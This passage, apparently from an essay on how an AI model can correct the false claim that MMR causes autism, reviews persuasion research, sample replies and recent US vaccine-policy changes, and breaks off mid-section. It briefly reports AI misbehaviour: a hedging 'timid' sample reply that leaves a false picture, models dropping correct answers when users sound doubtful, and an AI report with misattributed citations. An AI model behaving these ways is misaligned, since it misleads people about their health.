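Once the parent is willing to hear about autism, the assistant has to explain why the claim is false without provoking a backlash. Backlash can take three forms. The first is a *backfire effect*, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than before. The second is *reactance*, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to threaten their freedom to choose. For example, a parent might accept that MMR doesn't cause autism and still refuse the vaccine because the assistant pushed too hard. Third, the parent may close the chat.

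If corrections often backfired, the assistant would do better not to mention autism at all. To avoid reactance, which is resistance to feeling pressured, it could give the same facts without pushing the parent to agree. To keep the parent from leaving, it would have to be brief and put the most useful fact near the beginning.

### Whether corrections strengthen false beliefs

The fear that corrections backfire comes largely from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read a mock news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the students most inclined to believe the claim believed it more after reading the correction. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had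 no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had turned up. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) objects that other people then treated backfire as the main reason false beliefs persist, which the experiments did not show.

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues later randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages about MMR or a text about feeding birds (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014). One message, taken almost word for word from the CDC's website, set out the evidence against a link with autism. Parents who read it were less likely to agree that some vaccines cause autism. But among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, 45% of those who read it said they would be very likely to give a future child MMR, compared with 70% of those who read about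 birds.

The false belief became weaker, so this was not a backfire effect in the strict sense. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents gave up the autism claim and thought of other worries to defend their position. Reactance could also explain this result. The correction changed the belief but seemed to make the decision worse, which is the most troubling result in this literature for anyone counselling the parent in the example.

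That finding has not held up well. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) tested the same passage on a new sample of 585 parents and found no overall drop in intention to vaccinate. But only 38 of those parents had negative attitudes, and they were spread across four groups, so the study is a weak test of how the passage affects such parents. The "least favourable" third in the original study were not firm opponents either, as their average score was exactly in the middle of the scale. A correction may still make some parents who are already hostile to vaccines more opposed, but no larger trial has confirmed this.

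The political experiments have held up less well. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire, although they chose polarised subjects where it seemed most likely. The journalism organisation Poynter (2016) described an earlier draft covering 36 topics, in which only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. That effect disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply. Nyhan now accepts that backfire is extremely rare.

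Another worry was that repeating a myth to deny it makes it more familiar, and so more believable. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, found that a sheet setting vaccine myths beside the facts strengthened people's belief, measured a week later, that vaccines cause autism. But when Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and about three times as many people, the sheet weakened that belief. It did not backfire even among the most hesitant third of the sample.

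Ecker and colleagues also counted the participants whose answers became more anti-vaccine during the session. This happened to 20% of the control group, who had read only general advice about safe healthcare, and 5% of the group that read myths with facts. Some people's answers become more anti-vaccine whatever they read, so a doctor who sees one patient's views harden after a correction can easily blame the correction for a change that would have happened anyway.

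One group in the experiment saw the ten myths labelled as myths, with no facts beside them. The labels didn't backfire, but they didn't reliably reduce false beliefs either. An assistant that only tells the parent "that's a myth" will therefore probably achieve very little.

Factual corrections have limited effects. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) tested fact-checks on 10,600 people. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.16 points on a four-point scale. About two-fifths of that gain remained after two weeks, though this was only borderline significant. The most sceptical third of participants changed their beliefs least. The study found no effect on willingness to be vaccinated, although its design could have missed a small one. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a meta-analysis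 in which corrections of science misinformation had no significant effect on average.

So the assistant has little reason to fear that correcting the parent will strengthen the belief. The correction is more likely to have a small effect that fades and may not change the parent's decision. *From emergence to amplification* summarises research by Hoes and colleagues, which found that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people more suspicious of all information, including what is true. Studies of single claims tend to miss this side effect. A parent who already doubts every official source therefore has little need for general warnings about misinformation.

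### Which parts of an AI dialogue change beliefs

Most of these corrections were the same text for every reader, but a language model can answer the particular reasons a person gives. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a model instructed to argue them out of it. Belief fell by 20% on average, and people were still nearly as sceptical two months later, according to Bittel in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, an article from Costello's university. The effect was four to five times what the team had expected, and they rechecked all the data.

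The 2024 study couldn't show why this worked. People might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed being listened to, or given in because the replies were so long. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults that removed these features one at a time.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and wrote down what had persuaded them. A model condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The team kept only people who scored at least 50, and the average was about 81. In most conditions the participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI before rating the sentence again.

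| What the team changed | People | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Nothing: the standard debunking dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
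| Rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Nothing: the standard debunking dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a dialogue | 364 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs | 203 | 1.4 |

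Only removing evidence and argument made a clear difference. Costello and colleagues estimated that this weakened the effect by 7.2 points, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 11.4. The AI in that condition still told people their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It typically began by acknowledging the emotions behind the belief and asking the person to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. The result fits Ecker and colleagues' finding that labelling a myth as false does little without a fact to replace it.

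Warmth seemed to matter much less. When the team told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, the AI did far less to build rapport, yet belief fell just as much. The team also had a language model rate the AI's opening messages. Belief fell more when those messages had more evidence and more credible sources, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no measurable difference.

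Rapport may still help. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the total effect, so a gain of two or three points from a friendlier tone could have gone undetected. The condition without evidence also removed sources, precision and reasoning, so it is unclear which of these produced the effect.

The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect. Asking for short replies cut conversations from 1,226 words to 588, with no detectable loss of effect. An assistant may get only one chance, but a parent who reads one good paragraph and leaves may still get most of the benefit.

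The effect is large for this field, but most people kept their belief. Of those who began above the midpoint, 16.5% ended below it after the standard dialogue in the first experiment, and 23.1% did in the second. The figure was 1.5% after the unrelated conversation.

### How far this applies to people who distrust medicine

Few of the beliefs were medical. When Costello and colleagues sorted 2,188 participants' beliefs by topic, the largest named groups concerned the Kennedy assassination, hidden aliens and 9/11. Only 31 people said drug companies suppress cures, and 15 said Covid vaccines cause widespread serious harm, though some of the 895 beliefs that fitted no group may also have been medical. Among 14 people in the vaccine group who talked to an AI that used evidence, belief rose by 5.6 points on average. With so few people and no comparison group, the rise could easily be due to chance.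 But these participants most resemble the parent, and there is no sign in the experiments that the method worked on them.

Giving up a belief about the moon landings also has few consequences. The parent has already acted on the autism claim by refusing the vaccine, and changing course means admitting that they took a risk with their daughter's health. Costello and colleagues did find that the dialogue worked on people who called their theory very important to their view of the world, though that is different from being responsible for a child. It lowered their belief by 9.8 points relative to the unrelated chat, compared with 14.7 for everyone else, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

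Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that people with little trust in AI still moved by about 11 points. That is encouraging, but someone can distrust health agencies and trust ChatGPT completely, or distrust both. More worryingly, the dialogue worked less well on people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak. Many distrustful patients have heard the official case several times and rejected it, so the assistant will need to do better than repeat it.

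The two experiments measured belief minutes after the conversation, so they don't show whether people acted differently. Beliefs about vaccines can improve without any visible change in willingness to have one, as they did in Porter and colleagues' ten-country study.

Copying the method is also a problem because the standard AI had to counter even plausible or partly true beliefs, which made up over a quarter of those in the first experiment, according to the team's own automated check. An assistant that did the same with a patient whose doctors had missed a disease would be arguing against the truth and would probably be persuasive.

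A successful correction may not protect the parent against the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people, over a month, to judge whether news items were real. Talking to a persuasive AI raised their accuracy by 21% while they had its help. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. All the participants used the AI, so fatigue or harder items might explain some of the fall, but there is no sign that they learned to spot false news on their own. An assistant may do more lasting good by showing the parent how researchers tell a cause from a coincidence, because the same reasoning applies to the next alarming story.

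### Reactance and leaving

Costello and colleagues' experiments bear indirectly on reactance, which concerns freedom of choice. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or calling the exchange a debate, should have put them on guard, but neither clearly weakened the effect. However, nobody was asking them to do anything, so a participant who doubted that Oswald acted alone had no choice at stake, unlike a parent deciding about an injection.

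Research on health choices gives little help. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports that a hospital label meant to reduce consumption increased sales when it named a highly credible source. The researchers considered reactance as one of three explanations. Chance is also a strong possibility, because the effect appeared only in card payments at the emergency department machine. Reactance is as good an explanation as any for the drop in intention to vaccinate in the 2014 MMR trial. Nobody has shown that pressure from an assistant makes parents refuse a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted, but the assistant gains nothing by ordering parents about.

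The more common danger is probably that the user leaves the conversation, and paid experiments are badly suited to measuring this. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4% of those chatting about something else and 0.8% of those who got a single message. These were only 18, 5 and 3 people, and the debunking effect survived when the team counted every dropout as unpersuaded. But the participants were completing a paid task, and a parent without that incentive could leave before reaching the evidence.

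People who drop out of these studies also tend to be the ones a correction most needs to reach. In Reavis and colleagues' study, parents who dropped out had more negative views of vaccines than those who finished. Most of them left before reading anything about autism, so the correction didn't drive them away. But their absence means researchers learn least from such experiments about the people who most firmly refuse vaccines.

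### Combining empathy with refutation

Motivational interviewing puts the relationship first, whereas Costello and colleagues found that rapport hardly mattered. The two can be reconciled because every participant had described their belief and explained what convinced them before the AI responded. The questionnaire collected what a counsellor would learn by asking open questions. The experiments show that an AI can leave out warm remarks with little loss of effect once it knows a person's reasons and has their attention. They did not test an AI that lectures without first listening, as in the parent's case.

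*Empathetic refutational interviewing* (ERI) combines the two. Dawn Holford and colleagues developed it in a European project on vaccine misinformation, partly because health workers wanted to know how to answer false claims, which MI training does not cover, as *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* explains. It has four steps:

1. Ask open questions, and listen for what lies beneath the person's argument, such as fear, distrust or a religious conviction. Holford and colleagues call these "attitude roots".
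2. Affirm what is understandable or true in the person's position, without endorsing the misinformation.
3. Explain why the particular misconception is wrong and offer another explanation in its place, leaving the attitude root alone.
4. Give factual information about the vaccine.

The third step, refuting the claim, is the main departure from motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor offers information with permission but does not try to refute. The parent's doubts come from distrust of the agencies, so the assistant can refute the autism claim with the hospital records of Danish children, without asking the parent to trust an agency.

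Holford and colleagues tested empathetic refutation in online experiments where people judged a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. Hesitant participants trusted the doctor more and were more open to them when the refutation was empathetic than when it was general, or tailored but without empathy. The participants were judging someone else's consultation, which is easier than having one's own beliefs corrected.

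The headline results of the Romanian trial that compared ERI with MI are hard to interpret because patients of the ERI doctors started out with much more negative attitudes, which left more room for improvement. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* reports that after adjustment for this, neither method had a significant effect on attitudes. Patients of the ERI doctors were more willing to be vaccinated than patients of untrained doctors, and the result for MI was nearly as strong. The trial gives no good reason to prefer one method over the other, but it does suggest that direct refutation needn't offend people, since patients were about equally satisfied in all three groups.

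Doctors trained in ERI also found anti-vaccine arguments easier to handle after their training, while those trained in MI reported no clear change. One MI doctor told interviewers that they no longer contradict patients: "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'," before offering another side. This may work in a surgery, where the patient hears the rest. In a chat, replying "yes, it's true" to a claim that vaccines cause autism is a false medical statement, of a kind language models are already prone to make.

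ERI training also teaches doctors to praise patients. As in MI, the praise has to be true. General reassurance about a person's worth may not help much. Reavis and colleagues had parents write about a value that mattered to them, an exercise that has made people more receptive to other health messages. It did not make parents with negative attitudes more willing to vaccinate, and without the correction it seemed to make them less willing, though very few parents were involved.

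### A procedure for correcting a claim

No trial has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step rests on some of the evidence above and on the need for the assistant to be honest.

The assistant should name the claim once, in the version the user believes. This shows that the assistant has understood, and Ecker and colleagues' results suggest that it is safe. Getting the version right matters more than repeating the claim, because "MMR causes autism" may mean that the measles virus in the vaccine harms the brain, that a toddler's body cannot cope with three vaccines at once, or that mercury is to blame. Someone worried about mercury needs to hear that MMR has never contained the mercury-based preservative, and may think that a study of the vaccine as a whole doesn't address their concern.

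The assistant should next state the fact and explain what researchers did and what they found, so the user can judge the evidence. If it says only "That has been debunked," the user has no evidence to consider.

Then the assistant should respond to the user's actual reason, which is often not the claim itself. The parent's reason is another mother's story about a boy who stopped talking. With the woman who stopped her blood thinner, the assistant can't know her doctors' motives and needn't argue about them. She needs to know whether her clot still requires treatment, and the answer is the same even if her doctors are greedy.

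The assistant should give the risk in plain counts, with the same denominator for each group. "One in 100 with the vaccine and one in 100 without" is easier to understand than a ratio and harder to mistake for a sales pitch.

Finally, it should admit what is unknown and give an upper limit on the possible harm, so the parent can judge how much they would be risking. Saying only "We can't be completely sure" doesn't help them judge, because that is true of everything.

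*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* recommends the *Debunking Handbook* to health workers. The handbook uses a similar order, which it calls a fact sandwich: the fact, a warning about the myth, an explanation of how the myth misleads, and the fact again. This order suits a leaflet, whose author has to guess why the reader believes the myth, whereas an assistant can ask the user.

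### Correcting the claim about MMR and autism

The best single study for the parent comes from Denmark, where national registers record vaccinations and diagnoses. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, about 95% of whom had MMR. By the end, 6,517 of the children, about 1%, had an autism diagnosis. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The interval includes 1, so the assistant shouldn't claim that MMR protects against autism.

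The top of the interval shows how much harm the study could have missed. If the risk is 1%, a ratio of 1.02 would add about 0.02 percentage points, or two cases per 10,000 children.

Hviid and colleagues could not assign vaccines at random, and parents who refuse them may differ from other parents. If families who noticed early signs of autism tended to skip MMR, the unvaccinated group would contain more autistic children, and the study could miss a real harm. The team looked separately at children with an autistic brother or sister, whose parents had most reason to be wary, and found no increased risk for them either. Diagnoses also did not cluster in the period after vaccination. The 1998 paper that started the scare described 12 children and had no comparison group. Reavis and colleagues note that investigators later found it fraudulent.

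Suppose the parent has told the assistant about the boy and agreed to hear how researchers checked. The assistant could write:

"MMR doesn't cause autism. Researchers in Denmark followed about 657,000 children, and about 1 in 100 were diagnosed with autism, whether or not they had the vaccine. What that mother describes does happen. Some autistic children lose words in their second year, when most children have this vaccine, so by chance alone some will stop talking in the weeks after it. If the vaccine were the cause, you'd expect diagnoses to cluster after the shot, and they didn't. The vaccine didn't raise the risk for children with an autistic brother or sister either. No study can rule out a very small effect, but based on the Danish data, it would probably be under 2 extra cases in 10,000 children. I can't tell you why her son stopped talking. Does this address what worried you, or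 is there something else?"

The reply is about 150 words long, and its first sentence would still be useful if the parent read no further. As ERI recommends, the explanation of coincidence replaces the parent's account of the boy with another one instead of only rejecting it. It is also the part most likely to help when the parent next reads a story like this. The reply doesn't mention measles. In the 2014 trial, a mother's account of her baby's near-fatal measles made parents more worried about the vaccine's side effects, and neither that trial nor Ecker and colleagues' found that frightening material made parents more willing to vaccinate. The parent has already said they worry about measles, and the assistant can discuss it when they bring it up again.

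A more timid assistant might write: "There has been a lot of debate about MMR and autism. Most studies have not found a link, but research is ongoing and every child is different. You may want to weigh the risks and benefits with a healthcare professional you trust."

None of this is quite a lie, but the parent will come away with a false picture. "Debate" suggests that researchers are divided, and "most studies" suggests that some good ones did find a link. "Every child is different" implies that the girl might be one of the vulnerable few, which the Danish team examined and found no support for. The reply mentions uncertainty without saying how much there is, so the parent can imagine as much as they like. It also leaves out the boy. Somebody who already leans towards refusing will probably read it as permission.

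A scolding assistant might write: "That myth was debunked years ago. The doctor behind it was a fraud who lost his licence. One stranger's anecdote is not evidence, and stories like this are how children end up dying of measles. You have a responsibility to protect your daughter and the people around her."

This reply sounds far more certain than the timid one but contains no more evidence about MMR. It says the claim is false and attacks the man who made it famous, but the other mother's story doesn't depend on him. It resembles the "myths only" sheet in Ecker and colleagues' experiment, but adds blame. In Costello and colleagues' conversations, belief fell by about two points less for every extra tenth of the AI's claims that were moral or political, though the AI may have moralised more when the belief was hard to answer with facts. Nothing in the research suggests the reply would strengthen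 the parent's belief in the autism link. The parent would more likely stop reading at "one stranger's anecdote", still without an explanation of why the boy stopped talking.

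## Choosing sources for a user who rejects official ones

The Danish study will reassure the parent only if they trust the researchers. Adding "and the health agencies agree" doesn't help, because this parent thinks the agencies would call the vaccine safe whether or not it was.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 50% chance that MMR causes autism. If an agency would deny the link whether or not it existed, its denial is no evidence, and the parent's estimate should stay at 50%. Now suppose a research team would miss or hide a real link 20% of the time, and would correctly report no link 95% of the time if there was none. When that team reports no link, the chance falls to about 17%. The same finding from a second team with the same error rates, working separately in another country, lowers it to about 4%, provided the teams don't share a mistake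 or a funder.

The assistant therefore needs sources that would probably have reported a link if they had found one.

### What to offer instead of an agency's word

The assistant can start by linking to the study, explaining in a sentence or two what the researchers compared, and saying who paid them, even when the funding looks bad. Denmark's health ministry and the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for Hviid and colleagues' study. The foundation controls a drug company, though not one that makes MMR, and Hviid works at a government institute that helps supply Denmark's vaccines. A parent who discovers these ties alone may decide that the assistant was hiding them. The assistant can add that doctors recorded the diagnoses as part of ordinary care, and that other researchers can apply to use the same registers, so anyone who faked the result would risk exposure.

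Studies from other countries help most when their possible errors differ. Japan stopped giving MMR in 1993, after its mumps component caused cases of meningitis, and went back to separate vaccines. Honda, Shimizu and Rutter reported in 2005 that autism diagnoses in part of Yokohama kept rising among children born after the change. In the United States, Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) studied the insurance records of 95,727 children with older siblings. They found no added risk of autism from MMR, even for children whose older sibling was autistic.

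If a user believes that nobody has examined vaccine research critically, the assistant could cite a 2005 review of the MMR vaccine by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The reviewers called the safety reporting in MMR research "largely inadequate" but still concluded that a link with autism was unlikely. One of them, Tom Jefferson, later spent years pressing the drug company Roche to release unpublished trials of its flu drug Tamiflu.

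| Source | Doubt it helps to answer | What the parent could still object to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish registers, 2019 | American agencies controlled the data | Danish government money and staff |
| Yokohama, 2005 | Three vaccines at once are too many | Only a fairly large effect would have shown up |
| US insurance records, 2015 | Foreign results don't apply here, or some children are more vulnerable | US government money |
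| Cochrane review, 2005 | No critic has examined the research | The reviewers relied on other people's studies |

Funding from critics is weaker evidence than a critic's own judgement. SafeMinds, a group that suspects that vaccines cause autism, helped pay for an experiment in which Gadad and colleagues (2015) gave infant monkeys childhood vaccines, including MMR. They found no autism-like behaviour, and SafeMinds then questioned the result. An assistant can mention that SafeMinds helped pay for the study, but it can't claim that the group changed its mind.

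Sending the parent all of this would be another lecture. The assistant should pick the study that addresses the doubt they have expressed and offer to share the others. It should also cite only papers it has opened. Joe Riley's report from Perplexity looked well sourced, but one of the researchers it cited read it and found that it wasn't.

### Whether the messenger makes a difference

Who delivers a message can matter even when its content barely changes. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of Covid vaccines by Republican politicians, an endorsement by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported intentions to vaccinate 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than those who saw the neutral material.

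Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a similar message increased uptake. In October 2021, they showed people in 1,014 randomly chosen US counties YouTube advertisements featuring Donald Trump's recommendation of the vaccines. They estimated that the campaign produced about 103 extra vaccinations per county, or 104,000 in total, at a cost of around $1 each. A change of about a hundred doses is hard to detect in a county's total, so the true effect could be quite different.

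Psychologists often explain such results by saying that people believe a messenger who, surprisingly, seems to be speaking against their own side. That explanation only partly fits Trump, who took credit for developing the vaccines. Party loyalty may explain the results just as well, and an assistant can't draw on that loyalty.

A Czech experiment is easier for an assistant to copy. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that about 90% trusted the Covid vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. The team told a random half of 2,101 people the true figure. Over the next nine months, those people were about 4 percentage points more likely than the rest to get vaccinated. The effect was modest, and it came from one accurate fact about doctors' opinions, which many people who distrust agencies still respect. The same fact may have no effect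 on someone who thinks doctors are part of the deception.

KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes recent research in which people were more willing to share false claims when they were attributed to authoritative sources. An assistant should therefore establish what is true before considering whom the user would like to hear it from. One test of that choice is whether the assistant could comfortably explain it to the parent. It could say that the messenger has criticised drug companies for years and still reached this conclusion, but not that people with the parent's politics tend to like him.

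Messengers can also change their minds. An assistant that relied on Trump's word to argue for vaccines in 2021 would have trouble making the same argument now. *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that at a signing ceremony in August 2026, Trump said of the three vaccines in MMR that together "there could be a possibility they're quite lethal".

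### When official bodies disagree

The CDC has also changed its position. Good Morning America quotes its earlier page, which said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC replaced that page on 19 November 2025, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, keeps the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but adds an asterisk. Below the heading, the agency wrote that this is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out a link.

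An assistant that writes "the CDC confirms that vaccines don't cause autism" is now wrong about the CDC's position, which the parent can check in a minute on the CDC's web page. Further down that page, though, the CDC accepts that major reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with "a high strength of evidence". It then objects that the studies were only observational, that they may have missed vulnerable children, and that results from Denmark may not apply to American children, who follow a different vaccine schedule.

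Jain and colleagues' study largely answers the last two objections, because it followed American children and looked separately at those with autistic siblings. The first objection is correct, but a large observational study still limits how big any harm could plausibly be. The CDC has a better point about some other vaccines. It quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine report that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. If a user asks about that vaccine, the assistant should say that it has been studied less directly than MMR, and that a shortage of studies is not a sign of harm.

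In a separate change to the childhood schedule on 5 January 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs and which includes the CDC, cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child to 11. HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 18 and justifies the cut by comparing the United States with 20 other developed countries. Denmark, at the low end, vaccinates against 10 diseases. Measles, mumps and rubella stayed on the American list.

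Medical societies objected to both the content and the process. Georgetown CCF's *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), from a children's policy centre at Georgetown University, criticised HHS for bypassing its established procedure and relying on an assessment by two known vaccine sceptics. According to Consultant360, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) called the change "dangerous and unnecessary" and said it would keep publishing its own recommendations. The AAP and other groups also went to court, and on 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule and Kennedy's appointments to the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

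Trump responded on 10 August with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It backs the same list of 11 diseases and recommends replacing MMR with three single vaccines once these are available in the country. Kennedy's research into the causes of autism had by then produced no evidence of a link with vaccines (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*). The order would need action by the CDC and its advisory panel to take effect (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations*), but the panel could not meet while the injunction stood. On 6 October the administration asked an appeals court to lift the block on the appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).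 One judge could not tell what authority the lower court had relied on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*), so the block may not last.

Outside the United States, the World Health Organization reviewed the evidence in 2025 and again concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, according to the campaign group Voices for Vaccines, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). The countries that HHS used as models still recommend vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella. The administration says so itself, describing its core list as largely the vaccines that all of these countries recommend.

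For this parent, the officials' dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. The AAP, the World Health Organization and Kennedy's own department all recommend measles vaccination for a two-year-old. They differ over whether research has settled the autism question and whether to combine the three vaccines. A parent drawn to single shots should know that they are not yet available in the United States, so waiting for them would leave the girl unprotected for an unknown time, and that Japan's return to separate vaccines did not stop the rise in autism diagnoses.

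KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public* (2026) reports that HHS has started an initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries, and that some medical organisations worry about how people will perceive it. If the parent mentions the initiative, the assistant can welcome the research and explain that a decision to study something is not a finding.

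### America.gov and Kennedy's second opinion

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, an AI chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for the CBS News article *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

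A chatbot restricted to official sources will have trouble correcting those sources when they are wrong. On autism, for example, its obvious source is the revised CDC page. Such a chatbot is also poorly suited to the parent, who has already rejected the only sources it is allowed to use.

On the day of the launch, Kennedy made almost the opposite case for AI. According to Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, he told a "Make America Healthy Again" summit that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their own medical advice, and that officials could no longer tell people to trust the experts. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a rebuttal by the advocacy group Defend Public Health, quotes more of his argument. Kennedy said a patient may have a thousand-page medical record and six minutes with a doctor who can't possibly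 read it, but AI can, so its second opinion would be "much better informed than any doctor in the country."

Kennedy is right about the thousand pages, because a model that reads the whole record may notice a drug interaction or an old test result that a rushed doctor would miss. AI can also take on some routine work. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that AI can already do 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Patients are also entitled to check what officials tell them. Kennedy gives the example of a promise that a vaccine will stop infection and transmission, and this parent heard that promise about Covid. A good assistant would concede the point, then add that the vaccines still reduced severe illness.

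The argument is weaker on where the AI's information comes from. Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, told Perrone that AI draws together the medical literature, so its users are "actually getting" medical expertise. That is a little generous, because models also learn from forums and advertisements, but a model that answers well will rely mostly on research by the experts Kennedy wants to escape. His supporters will therefore get the answer that MMR doesn't cause autism. An HHS spokesperson gave Perrone a more defensible version of the argument: patients use AI to compare their records with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors".

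A second opinion also depends on what the patient reports. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes an experiment in which people took medical scenarios to chatbots and reached the right diagnosis 34% of the time, no better than people using a search engine. The chatbots did much better when given the scenarios directly. Newer models would probably score higher, but part of the problem was that people left out details they didn't know were important. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, says in Salud America!'s *Is AI a Reliable Source for Health Information?* that doctors are trained to ask about such symptoms.

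The larger worry is that the AI may not give a distrustful user an independent opinion. In several experiments, models dropped correct answers when a patient merely sounded doubtful. Somebody who consults an AI to escape their doctor's authority could therefore get back a better-written version of the opinion they started with.

### What "mainstream" should mean to an assistant

An assistant should define the mainstream view as what the weight of evidence supports, and treat agencies as fallible reporters of that evidence. The distinction usually makes no practical difference, because agencies employ people who read the studies carefully, but it matters when an agency changes its position or contradicts another agency.

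When health agencies disagree, the assistant should trace each statement back to the research behind it. It should give more weight to large studies that compared similar groups and could have detected a harm, especially when separate teams agree. If an agency has reversed itself, the assistant should look for the new evidence that prompted the change. It should not just count agencies, because several may be relying on the same review. It should also check whether the agencies disagree about facts. Denmark vaccinates against fewer diseases than the United States has done, but countries can agree about how well a vaccine works and still differ over whether to give it to every child.

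An assistant should follow public-health agencies by default when they agree and nothing suggests they are wrong, because language models misread papers, their developers have interests of their own, and agencies sometimes see unpublished safety data. When agencies conflict, the assistant has to judge between them, and choosing by evidence at least lets the user inspect the reasons. If it had instead deferred to the most official body, it would have given parents a different answer about autism on 20 November 2025 than on 18 November, with no new finding to explain the change.

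The rule supports a firm answer on MMR and autism. Teams in different countries used different methods and found no link, and the CDC's revised page criticizes those studies but doesn't cite a better one that found harm. The assistant should say that MMR doesn't cause autism and mention that the CDC now words its position differently. If Kennedy's researchers publish a strong study that finds a link, the assistant should weigh it like any other.

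The number of HPV vaccine doses is a harder case. As part of the January changes, the CDC cut its recommendation from two doses to one, saying that recent studies had found one equally effective, according to epocrates' *CDC intends to update childhood immunization schedule* (2026). The assistant should judge this part of Kennedy's programme on the evidence rather than by who proposed it. The World Health Organization had accepted a single dose as an option in 2022, Britain had moved to one in 2023, and a trial of more than 20,000 girls in Costa Rica found that one dose protected about as well as two for five years. There is less evidence about boys and about protection over decades. The assistant should tell a parent that one dose gives strong protection, explain what a second might add and why experts can reasonably prefer to keep it, and say that the court's suspension restored the two-dose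 recommendation for now.

### Rewriting the citation for this parent

The lecturing reply told the parent that "health agencies all over the world have confirmed that the vaccine is safe." If the parent asks why they should believe the research, the assistant could write:

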